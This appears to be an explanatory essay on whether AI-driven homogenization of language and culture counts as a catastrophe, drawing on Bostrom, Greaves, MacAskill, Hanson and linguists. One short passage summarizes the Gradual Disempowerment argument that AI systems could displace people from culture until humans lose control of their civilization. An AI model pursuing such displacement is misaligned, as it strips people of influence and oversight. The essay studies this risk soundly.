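# Should the loss of cultural and linguistic diversity through AI model monoculture count as a catastrophe?

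## What would make the loss of diversity a catastrophe

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini generate text using statistical patterns learned from huge quantities of existing text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) notes that more than a billion people use such models every week, most often for help with writing. Because a few companies supply most of that help, some researchers expect human writing, and then human ideas and customs, to become more alike. Whether a lasting loss of diversity would be a catastrophe depends on facts about models and people, and on how one defines a catastrophe.

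The British House of Commons is a small example. Mike Reader, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that many MPs use tools like ChatGPT every day to draft letters and speeches. Reader's office plays "ChatGPT Bingo", listening for stock phrases, and Reader thinks the chatbot probably wrote any speech that opens with "I rise to speak in support of". According to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*, the Conservative Tom Tugendhat made the same complaint in the chamber and pointed to the same phrase, which sounds American to British ears. The online magazine DESIblitz (2025) reported that "I rise to speak" appears 635 times in Hansard, the official record, for part of 2025, compared with 231 times in an earlier period.

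That count is weak evidence by itself, because the 2024 election brought in hundreds of new members, and new members copy the forms they hear around them. Software that detects AI-written text gives better evidence. Researchers in Sweden and Scotland trained detectors on thousands of parliamentary motions and estimated that a chatbot helped write around 300 in the last Swedish session, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reported that the use of AI in Westminster motions quadrupled in four years and that none of the MPs concerned had disclosed it.

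These politicians came to sound alike without anyone ordering them to. Each had something to write and little time, and many turned to the same source for help. Reader, for example, receives more than 500 emails a week and thinks AI is necessary to cope with them.

Model monoculture means that very many people rely on one AI model, or on several that behave alike. It can occur even when companies compete. *The Strange Case of Elias Thorne* (Prada, 2026) described how chatbots from different companies kept inventing the same man, with the same name.

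Homogenization is a fall in variety across a population's writing, ideas, beliefs or practices, whatever happens to the quality of each item. Monoculture may cause homogenization but is distinct from it. If one model gave every user something different, people could all depend on it and stay as varied as before. Homogenization can also occur while quality improves, as it would if every speech in the Commons became clearer but they all came to sound the same.

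Linguistic diversity includes both variety between languages, meaning how many languages people speak and how many speakers each has, and variety within a language, meaning its dialects and styles. Variety between languages depends on parents passing their languages on to their children. The two kinds can move in opposite directions. For example, English could lose its regional turns of phrase while Welsh gains speakers. Most of the measurements concern variety within a language. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), for instance, found that when models polished and rewrote people's texts, the spread in the complexity of the writing shrank by 21 to 50%.

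That is still far from cultural narrowing, a lasting fall in the number or distinctness of the ways of life, values and practices that people follow. Members who open their speeches identically may still vote against each other. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that models nonetheless contribute to such narrowing because they also affect the perspectives people take and the way they reason. They add that the drift is toward the norms of English-speaking, richer and more privileged people rather than a neutral middle, so some groups would give up much more than others.

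### Two measures of variety

Pairwise similarity is the average likeness across all pairs of items in a set. In TWiT.tv's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent opened five fresh chats with GPT-6 and asked each time for a short text canceling dinner with a friend. Three replies contained "I need to cancel dinner tonight". The other two were identical and contained "I won't be able to make dinner tonight". Five replies make ten pairs. If a pair scores 1 when both replies cancel in the same words and 0 otherwise, the first three replies yield three matching pairs and the other two yield one, so the average is 0.4. Researchers usually score likeness by degrees, counting shared words or using a second program to estimate how close two texts are in meaning, but they average the scores the same way.

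Sargent also asked for the capital of Australia five times and got Canberra every time. The pairwise similarity of those answers is 1, the maximum, and nobody would want it lower. A high score shows that a set is uniform, but whether that is a loss depends on what kind of thing is in the set.

The effective number is the number of equally common types that would give the diversity actually observed. To find it, take the share *p* of each type, multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. That gives the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, and the effective number is its exponential:

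effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

If four styles of writing each account for a quarter of all texts, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective number of styles is 4. If one style grows to 85% and the others shrink to 5% each, the entropy falls to about 0.59 and the effective number to about 1.8, so the texts are a little less varied than if they were split evenly between two styles. Pairwise similarity also rises. If two texts count as alike when they share a style, the chance that two texts drawn at random are alike goes from 0.25 to 0.73 (0.85² plus three times 0.05²).

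All four styles in this example survive, and each rare one still has users from whom it could spread again. If those users gave up the rare styles, the effective number would fall only from 1.8 to 1. That drop would be smaller than the one before it but harder to undo, so the size of a drop is a poor guide to its permanence. In this simple form, the effective number also does not account for how different the types are, so four dialects of one language count as much as four unrelated languages.

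### Three standards for a catastrophe

Companies already list the loss of cultural diversity among the harms of AI. IBM's *Impact on cultural diversity risk for AI*, an entry in the firm's atlas of AI risks, describes systems that overrepresent some cultures and so make culture and thought more homogeneous. Congestion and unemployment are also harms, but calling something a catastrophe is a stronger claim. People who use the word may be applying any of three standards.

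One standard for a catastrophe is great harm to people now living. A global catastrophe does very serious harm to people across the world, whether or not humanity recovers, as the influenza pandemic of 1918 did when it killed tens of millions. Cultural narrowing could meet this standard only through its effects on living people. Sourati and colleagues argue in their review that varied ways of speaking and reasoning sustain creativity, problem-solving and the capacity to adapt. A population that had come to reason alike might share a blind spot when a pandemic or a financial crisis arrived. People whose dialect or mother tongue loses standing suffer more directly. These harms are real but diffuse, and no one has shown that they approach the scale of the 1918 pandemic.

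A second standard is the effect on humanity's whole future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is the realization of such a risk. Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length could lie ahead if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. On that estimate, lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. He concludes that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, put avoiding existential catastrophe first. Calling cultural narrowing an existential catastrophe therefore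 means claiming that it deserves a share of that priority.

Bostrom grades risks by scope and severity, with probability as a further dimension. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all or nearly all future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means the harm either kills people or drastically and permanently reduces their quality of life. An existential risk must be at least pan-generational and at least crushing.

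Narrowing could easily reach the top of the scope scale. If languages and customs vanish and nothing as distinct replaces them, every later generation inherits less. People disagree about how severe this would be. In his examples for the grid, Bostrom classifies the destruction of cultural heritage as endurable, one column short of crushing, and the destruction of one original Picasso as imperceptible. People in a world with few traditions left might still live long and comfortable lives. Anyone who classifies narrowing as crushing has to explain why those lives, or that world, would be drastically worse than what could have been.

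Bostrom also sorts existential risks into four classes, three of which leave humanity alive. He defines the classes by their relation to "technological maturity", the point at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

| Class | What happens | Where cultural narrowing could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Nowhere directly; converging customs kill no one |
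| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | If uniform thinking stopped discovery for good |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | If a rich and capable civilization lacked the variety that would have given it most of its value |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later developments ruin permanently | If the narrowing came only after a good start |

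The loss of diversity fits most naturally under what Bostrom calls flawed realization, in which the future is "dismally and irremediably" flawed. He uses "irremediably" to mean that no one can feasibly correct the flaw later, and "dismally" to mean that only a small part of the attainable value is realized. One of his examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds but without some other crucial ingredient. Defenders of diversity could argue that variety is that ingredient, or that a humanity with only one set of values has lost the means of noticing its mistakes. The second argument is about lock-in, a state in which some values, beliefs or institutions dominate and can no longer be displaced. Either argument has to show that only a small part of the attainable value would be realized, so a future that is somewhat duller than it might have been would not qualify.

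How much has to be lost, and must the loss actually come about? The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes two definitions. By the first, an event is an existential catastrophe if it brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future as things in fact turn out. No one living through the event could be certain that it qualified, since a state of affairs that looks permanent may end. The other definition replaces actual value with expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. In symbols, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

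E(*V*) − E_C(*V*) > α × [E(*V*) − E_X(*V*)]

where E(*V*) is the expected value of the future as matters stand, E_C(*V*) is what it would be if *C* occurred, and E_X(*V*) is what it would be if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. The bracket therefore gives the worth of humanity's future, and α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% reasonable too. She also inclines to count what *C* would bring about and not what *C* would be evidence of. A survey in 2060 showing that half the world's languages had no young speakers would be dreadful news, but the survey would not be the catastrophe.

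The two definitions can give very different results, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose homogenization has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, and that it would destroy 60% of the future's value if it did but cause no lasting damage otherwise. The expected loss is 6%, well below both thresholds. Yet under the definition based on actual value, with α at 50%, there is a 10% chance that the process will prove to have been an existential catastrophe, and work to prevent it would count as reducing existential risk. If the chance of permanence rises to 90%, the expected loss becomes 54%, which exceeds the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. Permanence does not have to be certain. Greaves counts a world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if it has a 1% chance of falling.

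Both definitions refer to an event, but a culture narrows gradually over decades. Greaves gives a variant that suits slow change better. Under this variant, a catastrophe has occurred between two times if the expected value of the future, given the objective chances at each time, has dropped far enough.

Nearly all the stock examples of existential catastrophe are losses of welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them. Greaves remarks in a note that a sufficiently large loss of some other kind of value could, in principle, count as well. This matters here because the inhabitants of a uniform world might be perfectly content. But the loss would have to be very large. Suppose that narrowing destroyed all the value that variety has for its own sake but left welfare untouched, and that the two kinds of value add up. For this to count as an existential catastrophe, variety would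 have to be worth more than all the future's welfare put together if α is 50%, and more than nine times as much if α is 90%.

By the remaining standard, the destruction of something irreplaceable is a catastrophe whatever its total effect. People call the burning of a great library or the death of a language's last speaker a catastrophe without first estimating the effect on later centuries. Later happiness does not make up for such a loss, because the thing was valuable for being that particular thing. But irreplaceable things are very common. A species of beetle and a Picasso are both irreplaceable, and Bostrom classes the loss of either as imperceptible. Anyone who adopts this standard therefore needs to explain which losses are grave enough to count as catastrophes.

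Bostrom's article offers two considerations in favor of thinking that the loss of diversity could be a catastrophe. He imagines an event that reduces biodiversity and has no other significant effect. If we are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but sure that losing it would do no good, we have a reason to prefer that the event not happen. The same reasoning applies to languages if losing them brings no benefit, though some people dispute that condition. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who grounds concern for the future in loyalty to a shared human project. Adams includes in that project people's cultural traditions, "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity", and holds that the shape and continuity of history matter in addition to the quality of life at any one time. On such a view, a future in which those traditions ended could go badly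 wrong even if everyone in it lived well.

### What the full case has to establish

Anyone who ranks the narrowing of culture by AI with the existential catastrophes has to defend four claims together. Someone who thinks each claim is 70% likely, and that the claims are independent, should put the probability that all four are true at about 24%.

1. **Variety is falling.** The fall has to show up in what people write, believe, speak and do, and not only in the output of the models. It also has to be a net fall, since people may become more alike in one respect while they diverge in another.

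2. **AI models cause a substantial part of the fall.** Languages were disappearing before anyone had a chatbot, and Sourati and colleagues themselves trace some of the earlier contraction to global communication technologies. If models merely accompany a decline that schools, cities and television set going, then changing the models will not stop it.

3. **The fall cannot be reversed.** Here much depends on whether there is a strong feedback loop, in which models learn from people, influence them, and then learn from what they influenced. A global catastrophe does not require this claim, because it may be followed by recovery. An existential one does, or at least requires that recovery be very unlikely.

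4. **What is lost is valuable enough.** For an existential catastrophe, "enough" means a large share of everything the future could have been worth. Those who care about irreplaceable things can ask for much less: that a particular language or way of life was precious, and that it is gone.

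## The view that permanent narrowing would cost humanity its future

People can rank cultural narrowing with the existential catastrophes without thinking any particular custom or language precious. For them variety is useful because it helps humanity find out that it has been wrong. Their argument has six steps:

1. Some of our present values are probably badly mistaken, in ways we cannot see.
2. People in the past corrected such mistakes, the acceptance of slavery among them, partly because some groups dissented and had room to say so.
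3. A single worldwide culture would contain fewer dissenters and face no rivals.
4. It would therefore correct its mistakes more slowly, or never.
5. If that culture became permanent, its mistakes would become permanent too.
6. A grave enough mistake, kept up forever, would destroy most of what the future could have been worth.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and the economist Robin Hanson have each defended some of these steps, but they disagree about what would go wrong.

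Suppose that each of ten equally large cultures independently has an even chance of adopting some ruinous norm. The chance that all ten adopt it is 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 2 for a single worldwide culture. Yet the expected share of humanity living under the norm is one half in both cases. Having ten cultures makes it nearly certain that at least one avoids the mistake, but this helps everyone else only if the other cultures learn from those that did or lose ground to them. MacAskill puts his hopes in learning, whereas Hanson stresses losing ground.

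### MacAskill on moral exploration

Most of the argument comes from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks our values are mistaken largely on historical grounds, since for most of recorded history people, including philosophers, took slavery for granted. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagined a world in which the Nazis had won the war and people looked back on the murder of the Jews and congratulated themselves on their moral progress. He concluded that we are "very far away from the moral truth" and should not lock in Western values either. By itself, the thought experiment supports only the weaker claim that feeling sure of one's progress is no evidence of having made any. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill adds that most utopias since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian to later readers, and he expects our descendants to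 find ours abhorrent.

MacAskill's main example of a corrected mistake is abolition. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* recounts how religious dissenters set it in motion in the 18th century. One of them, the Quaker Benjamin Lay, ran a sword through a hollowed-out book that hid a bladder of red juice at a 1738 Quaker meeting attended by slaveholders. The Quakers disowned him, but by 1776 those in Philadelphia had forbidden their members to own slaves. MacAskill thinks abolition was not inevitable, and that slavery might have lasted far longer with different activists or none.

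*What We Owe the Past*, a critique in the journal Logos, calls MacAskill's understanding of history "strangely naive" and uses his account of British abolition as its main example. Enslaved people knew slavery was wrong without Quakers telling them, and in Saint-Domingue they freed themselves by force and founded Haiti in 1804. The argument against permanent narrowing can accommodate much of this criticism, because it requires only that people outside the consensus were able to push for change, as both rebels and preachers did.

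MacAskill compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, the period before China's unification when Confucians, Legalists and others competed for influence. He likens such periods to molten glass, which can be blown into many shapes before it cools. Values could become fixed again if one power conquered the rest, or if one culture outgrew the others through immigration, births or greater skill in new environments. He argues that once the world shared a single set of values, those values would face much less pressure to change.

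Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, gives reasons for expecting this. Moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, and a worldwide government or a country without rivals would lose one of the historical pressures to change. Winners also tend to remove opponents. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. MacAskill also suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations thinking differently from their parents. If people could design their successors' opinions, that source of dissent would disappear.

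He therefore wants a "morally exploratory" world that keeps its options open, with free speech, political experiments, more cultural and political diversity where possible, and resistance even to small-scale lock-ins. Ideally, humanity would spend centuries on a "long reflection", safe from disaster, before doing anything irreversible. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage from the book in which he says that if lock-in is coming anyway, it would be better for open-minded values to win than parochial ones, but that removing the risk of lock-in would be better still.

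Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that the Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period. Many schools survived because no empire existed to choose among them. Anyone who values pluralism should therefore study the institutions that sustain it, and Schliesser complains that MacAskill says almost nothing about them and treats technology as the deciding cause. He also notes that the book elsewhere describes our own age as one of "homogeneity" and a "single global culture", which is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's comparison of the present to molten glass that can still take many shapes. If the world is already that uniform, the danger is nearer than MacAskill suggests, but less of it is due to AI.

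### Dystopias that nobody intended

MacAskill's examples mostly involve someone who wants to win, but Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, allows for a bad future that no one wanted. He defines an unrecoverable dystopia as a world with its civilization intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He counts this as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilization. In Bostrom's classification, it would usually count as flawed realization or permanent stagnation.

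Ord sorts these dystopias by who wants them. A few people may force one on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Most people may want one because they cannot see what is wrong with it. Or nobody may want one, but people may end up in it because choices that are sensible for each person combine to ruin everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander invented an extreme case of this last kind, a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but they keep to it because the others would kill whoever stopped first.

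Homogenization by AI partly fits this structure. Members of parliament drifted into the same phrases, though nobody punishes a member for writing a speech unaided. People who had grown up in a uniform culture would also probably approve of it, so nearly everyone could come to endorse a narrowing that nobody chose. Ord's examples of dystopias that people might want include a world that never recognizes some grave injustice and so goes on committing it.

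Many lasting injustices would not be bad enough to meet the standard of "little or no value." Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* questions whether so much should depend on that threshold. Working to prevent a smaller but still permanent loss might do more good in expectation than working to prevent extinction, if the smaller loss is easier to prevent. Those who accept this can treat narrowing as a priority without claiming that a narrower culture would lose most of the future's value.

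In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe another disaster that nobody intends, this one centered on AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. People had to make a culture, pass it on and enjoy it, so customs that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems can now compete with people as artists, companions and decision-makers. As they take over more of these roles, they could spread stories and creeds whether or not these do people any good. People hand over each task because the machine is cheaper or better, and they may end up unable to influence their civilization or to regain that influence.

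Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more about whether culture still needs people than about how varied it is. A thousand different machine-made cultures would worry them as much as a single one if none of them needed people, and more than a dull, uniform culture that people still made for themselves. Measurements showing that human writing has become more alike therefore give their view little direct support. A more relevant measure would be the share of songs, news and friendships that machines supply.

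### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson warns that culture is losing the process that used to correct it. His February 2025 blog post, *Our Big Oops*, compares humanity to a driver, who stays on the road by seeing and steering well enough for the car's speed and the bends. Similarly, a culture stays "adaptive", meaning able to survive and reproduce itself, if cultures vary enough and selection between them is strong enough to keep up with changes in the environment and the culture's own random changes.

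Hanson writes that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were largely independent and reluctant to change. War, famine and disease tested them constantly, and when one adopted a harmful norm its neighbors soon replaced it. Nation-building then merged them into a few hundred national cultures, which have since merged into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of peace and wealth. Meanwhile the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, whereas population once took roughly a thousand years to double, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. All four conditions have got worse together. Hanson worries about norms that no one can change alone, but not about technology and business methods, which individuals and firms can vary easily and which still improve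 fast.

Low fertility is his best evidence, because a population that keeps failing to replace itself will shrink. The other trends he suspects, among them legal complexity and heavy spending on education and medicine, are much weaker evidence, because one can dislike them without having any reason to think they make a society less likely to survive.

The claim that there is one world culture is also open to question. According to *Worldwide divergence of values*, an analysis of values across countries, values are diverging along geographical and religious lines, and countries with similar religions hold similar values even after allowing for wealth and location. Hanson could answer that he is talking about elites, and that elites in Lagos and London may agree with one another even if their compatriots do not. That is possible, but he should then count the differences among their compatriots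 as remaining cultural variety.

Hanson projects that population and the economy will peak and decline, and that innovation will then stop. He expects insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who double their numbers every twenty years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. Fifteen doublings in 300 years would turn some 400,000 Amish into about 13 billion, but only if fifteen generations kept both the faith and the birth rate. Hanson expects these groups to grow rich and peaceful, form a monoculture of their own and then drift as well. In a more recent post, Hanson (2026) writes that civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely".

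### Fixed values and drifting ones

MacAskill's main fear is that values will stop changing, while Hanson fears that they will keep changing for the worse, with nothing to stop them. An endless cycle of rise and fall might keep humanity from ever reaching what Bostrom calls technological maturity, even though no set of values would stay dominant and so none would be locked in.

They also mean different things by a mistake. MacAskill means a moral wrong, while Hanson means a norm that makes its followers die out. A norm can be morally wrong without making its followers die out, since slaveholding societies lasted for thousands of years. Hanson thinks that modern people may be reverting to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war, domination and religion. Many people would call much of this progress. MacAskill writes that a society is not morally better because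 it has more children or a faster-growing economy, and he trusts reason, empathy and persuasion to improve moral views. Hanson replies to anyone unmoved by survival that a lineage has to exist to achieve anything else. This gives people a reason to care about survival, but it doesn't settle how much of what they value they should give up for it.

Hanson criticized MacAskill in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post from the day the book came out. He agrees that the future matters enormously and that the world needs more institutional experiments. But he thinks MacAskill's use of "lock-in" conflates a takeover, in which an immortal power imposes its values on everyone, with a long competition, in which many rivals struggle until the fittest values are the most common.

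Immortality alone is not enough to cause a takeover or keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change, and even software decays. Hanson concludes that the danger depends on a single AI rapidly outgrowing everyone else, which he doubts will happen. MacAskill's 2025 essay weakens this part of the criticism by describing several other routes to permanence, such as AI systems that enforce a constitution.

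Hanson's point about competition is harder to answer. MacAskill would like norms or laws that stop any country from becoming too populous, and he worries that unchecked competition would favor whichever ideologies fight best. He acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which humanity must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to restrain competition everywhere could itself lock in the world's values, and would probably bring convergence much faster than competition would.

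Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes a partial remedy: giving major new laws and institutions an expiry date. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution naturally lapses after 19 years, and Intelsat, the international satellite project, whose founders began with interim agreements and started to renegotiate them five years later. But an expiry date is useful only if those in charge respect it. MacAskill describes how a world government that was secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, and then the forty after that.

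Hanson's own remedies have moved toward "deliberate steering" of culture. In *the end of culture*, from July 2026, he rejects breaking the world into insular units as terrible or infeasible. He would instead replace accidental variation and selection with steering by more competent governments, perhaps run for profit, which people would reward for keeping their societies adaptive. A government able to steer a whole culture looks much like the central power he had warned MacAskill about.

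Hanson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues even more sharply about AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that competition among AI systems will produce vigorous new cultures, and he fears that laws tying AI to human culture would prevent this. One reader answered that the obvious adaptation for such cultures would be to cut humans out altogether, the outcome that *Gradual Disempowerment* warns against.

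### When people agree because they have learned something

Abolition is an awkward example for anyone defending variety, because it made societies more alike. In 1700, societies differed widely over whether people could own other people and, if so, whom. In 1981, Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery. The world's laws on slavery are now less varied and far better. Doctors everywhere have also come to accept that germs cause disease, and losing the alternative theories has not harmed medicine.

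Variety also preserves bad practices. If the ten cultures in the earlier calculation never influenced one another, we should expect half of humanity to live under the ruinous norm forever. *Paradox of diversity*, a study of how societies innovate, concludes that differences in people's cultural traits offer the most potential for new ideas but can also harm innovation. Large, well-connected societies have an advantage because people in them can combine more ideas. Hanson concedes that splitting the world into small groups would greatly reduce innovation.

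Defenders of exploration reply that we cannot yet tell good convergence from bad. The Nazis' heirs in MacAskill's thought experiment would be as sure as we are that their agreement came from learning. Defenders conclude that we should keep the alternatives open until we can tell the difference.

The reply is right about how agreement feels to the people who agree, but how they came to agree is also evidence. If people start with very different views, hear the same objections and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is some evidence that the conclusion is true. The religious unity of southern France after the crusade was no evidence for Catholic doctrine, because the people who disagreed had been killed. Agreement through AI models would fall somewhere between these cases. Nobody would be silenced, but if a billion people adopt an opinion because similar models suggested it, their agreement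 adds little to the evidence behind the models' suggestion.

Waiting also prolongs the suffering of people who live under harmful customs. A girl whose family marries her off at thirteen gains little from humanity keeping its options open. MacAskill's proposals can allow for this, because free speech and persuasion let people argue against a custom or abandon it. The proposals protect the ability to dissent without protecting every existing practice.

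The argument therefore gives only indirect support to saving languages and dialects. Benjamin Lay shared a language and a faith with the slaveholders he condemned. People who argued fiercely in one language would be better protected against error than speakers of a thousand languages who all shared one morality. By this standard, identical phrases in speeches and essays are a danger only if people's convictions also converge.

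The online essay *Is there a looming Cultural Omnicide?* argues that models learn mainly from Western, English-language text and so reproduce its assumptions that progress is linear and optimization is good. Traditions that exist mostly in speech or in unscanned manuscripts are missing from their training data. Everyone who relied on such models would then inherit the same blind spots. The essay gives no source for its claim that about 90% of human culture could soon die. Its opening example is the Marubo, a small Amazonian people who supposedly lost their customs within months of getting satellite internet, but a reader pointed out that the tribe was suing The New York Times over its report on them. The proposed mechanism is still plausible. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that people who consult the models stop raising objections they would otherwise have raised, and unraised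 objections are much harder to count than repeated phrases.

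## The view that each lost language or way of life is a catastrophe in itself

The Lardil people of Mornington Island, in northern Australia, had a second vocabulary called Damin, which men learned during initiation. It had fewer than 200 words, but speakers could express almost any idea with them. In the early 20th century the local mission forbade initiation, and by 1992 the last fluent user of Damin had died. Its loss probably did not worsen humanity's long-run prospects. But Ken Hale, a linguist who had studied Damin, wrote in the essay collection *Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss et al., 1992) that its destruction "must be ranked as a disaster".

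Hale did not need to estimate the effect on later centuries to call the loss of a language a catastrophe. On this view, a cultural loss can be a catastrophe when it happens, either because it harms the people who outlive what they lost or because what was lost was worth keeping for its own sake.

### Outliving a way of life

The philosopher Jonathan Lear built *Radical Hope* (2006) around a remark by Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow. The Crow had lived in the western United States by hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes, until the government pressured them to move onto a reservation in the late 19th century. In the late 1920s, Plenty Coups told an interviewer that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". Since many things did happen to the Crow in those years, Lear asks what the words could mean if they are more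 than an expression of sadness.

His answer is based on the Crow practice of counting coups. A warrior who faced an enemy would mark a line by planting a stick in the ground, and then had to hold that line or die. Lear thinks this mattered so much because nomadic hunters had no fixed borders and had to make their rivals recognize moving ones. A warrior had always been able to try this and fail, but on the reservation he could no longer even try, because without war between tribes, nothing he did with a stick would count as a coup. Lear illustrates the difference with restaurants. A diner can order a buffalo burger and learn that the last buffalo is dead, but in a future without restaurants, nothing anyone does would amount to ordering.

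In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Charles Taylor explained why modern readers find this hard to grasp. If classical concerts ended tomorrow, a violinist would suffer badly but could still succeed as a parent, a churchgoer or an activist. Crow roles were not separate in this way. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits in war, and the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge. A man who could not pass on a warrior's skills no longer knew what being a father involved. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

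Bostrom classifies the destruction of cultural heritage as endurable. Lear's account suggests that for the people inside a culture, this loss can be much closer to crushing. But the argument depends on the tight integration Taylor describes, which most users of AI models do not have. A student whose essays now sound like everyone else's is in a milder version of the violinist's position. The devastation Lear describes is a more realistic danger for a small people whose children stop following its practices.

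The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's "Radical Hope"*, complained that Lear wavers between a way of life becoming impossible and its becoming unintelligible. Plenty Coups could no longer count coups, but he could still explain what doing so had meant. The difference is important because once nobody can explain a practice, the survivors' descendants cannot tell what they are missing.

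The Crow also recovered in part. Plenty Coups had reported a dream that foretold the end of the old life and advised the Crow to listen like the chickadee, a bird they associated with learning by watching others. He led them into farming and urged the young to go to university, and the Crow kept control of large territories by sending delegations to Washington. Lear calls this attitude "radical hope", hope for a good that one does not yet have the concepts to describe. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought such cooperation dishonorable. The recovery did not bring back what the Crow had lost, so a catastrophe in Lear's sense can be survivable but irreversible.

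Losing a practice that few would defend can also devastate people. The Crow system of honor required war on neighboring peoples, and its loss still devastated the Crow. How much people suffer when a practice ends is therefore a poor guide to whether it should have continued.

### What the linguists say disappears

In a 1992 essay, Krauss forecast that 90% of the world's languages would die or be doomed in the coming century, and called this a "catastrophic destruction of the linguistic world". He asked whether people should mourn Eyak, an Alaskan language which then had only two elderly speakers, any less than the panda. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied in *Another view of endangered languages* (1992) that many responsible linguists disagreed. Krauss applied the word "catastrophic" to the losses as a whole, while Hale used comparable language about a single tradition.

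When a language disappears, some evidence about the human mind disappears with it. English distinguishes *cat* from *cats*, but nobody could tell from English alone whether the underlying contrast is between singular and everything else or between plural and everything else. Hale points out that Hopi has both contrasts. Its determiners (words like "the" and "that") mark whether something is singular, while its verbs mark whether it is plural. To speak of exactly two things, a Hopi speaker combines a non-singular determiner with a non-plural verb.

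Damin is a richer example. It replaced ordinary Lardil's 19 pronouns with two words, one for any group that includes the speaker and one for any that does not. The verb *tiiti* covered eating, giving, stealing and going, while *titi*, with a short first vowel, covered harmful acts such as biting and cutting. Whoever devised Damin had worked out how to break the meanings of a whole vocabulary into parts, and Hale thought it possible that no other system of analysis had done this so thoroughly.

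Literature can vanish too, since some verse and song depend on the sounds and word forms of one language. Two books from 2000, David Crystal's *Language Death* and Daniel Nettle and Suzanne Romaine's *Vanishing Voices*, made the case to general readers and added local knowledge of nature to the list of what is lost. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2026), in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*, examines these arguments one at a time, although he shares the activists' sympathies. He quotes a report that the Hanunóo, farmers in the Philippines, have forty expressions for types of soil, and that drug researchers found the cancer medicine vinblastine by following up folk remedies based on the rosy periwinkle. Davis thinks the argument from local knowledge is good for an isolated language in Amazonia and poor for a dialect in a well-traveled part of Europe. Even in Amazonia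 the argument is incomplete, because researchers can learn and record what a plant does whether or not later generations speak the language.

Romaine claims, more boldly, that a view of the world dies with each language. A traditional Hawaiian word for sulfur means "the excrement of Pele", the volcano goddess, and it belongs to a network of words that link people, land and gods. The borrowed word *sulufura* has no such links. Davis wonders whether these are more than colorful myths that people could tell equally well in English. The effects of language on thought that psychologists have measured are small. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers tell two shades of blue apart about an eighth of a second faster when the shades have different names.

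Davis concludes that scientific interest justifies recording a language carefully, but not the far greater expense of keeping a community of speakers. In *Language Loss and Illocutionary Silencing* (2019), the philosopher Ethan Nowak adds that usefulness doesn't explain why losing a language matters, since most of us would still think the loss significant even if we knew in advance that the language had nothing to teach linguists.

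### Why a better replacement does not cancel the loss

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, tried to explain this intuition by defending a bias toward keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. People value some things as the particular things they are, and others because of a personal relation to them. In both cases, they don't treat the thing as interchangeable with something more valuable.

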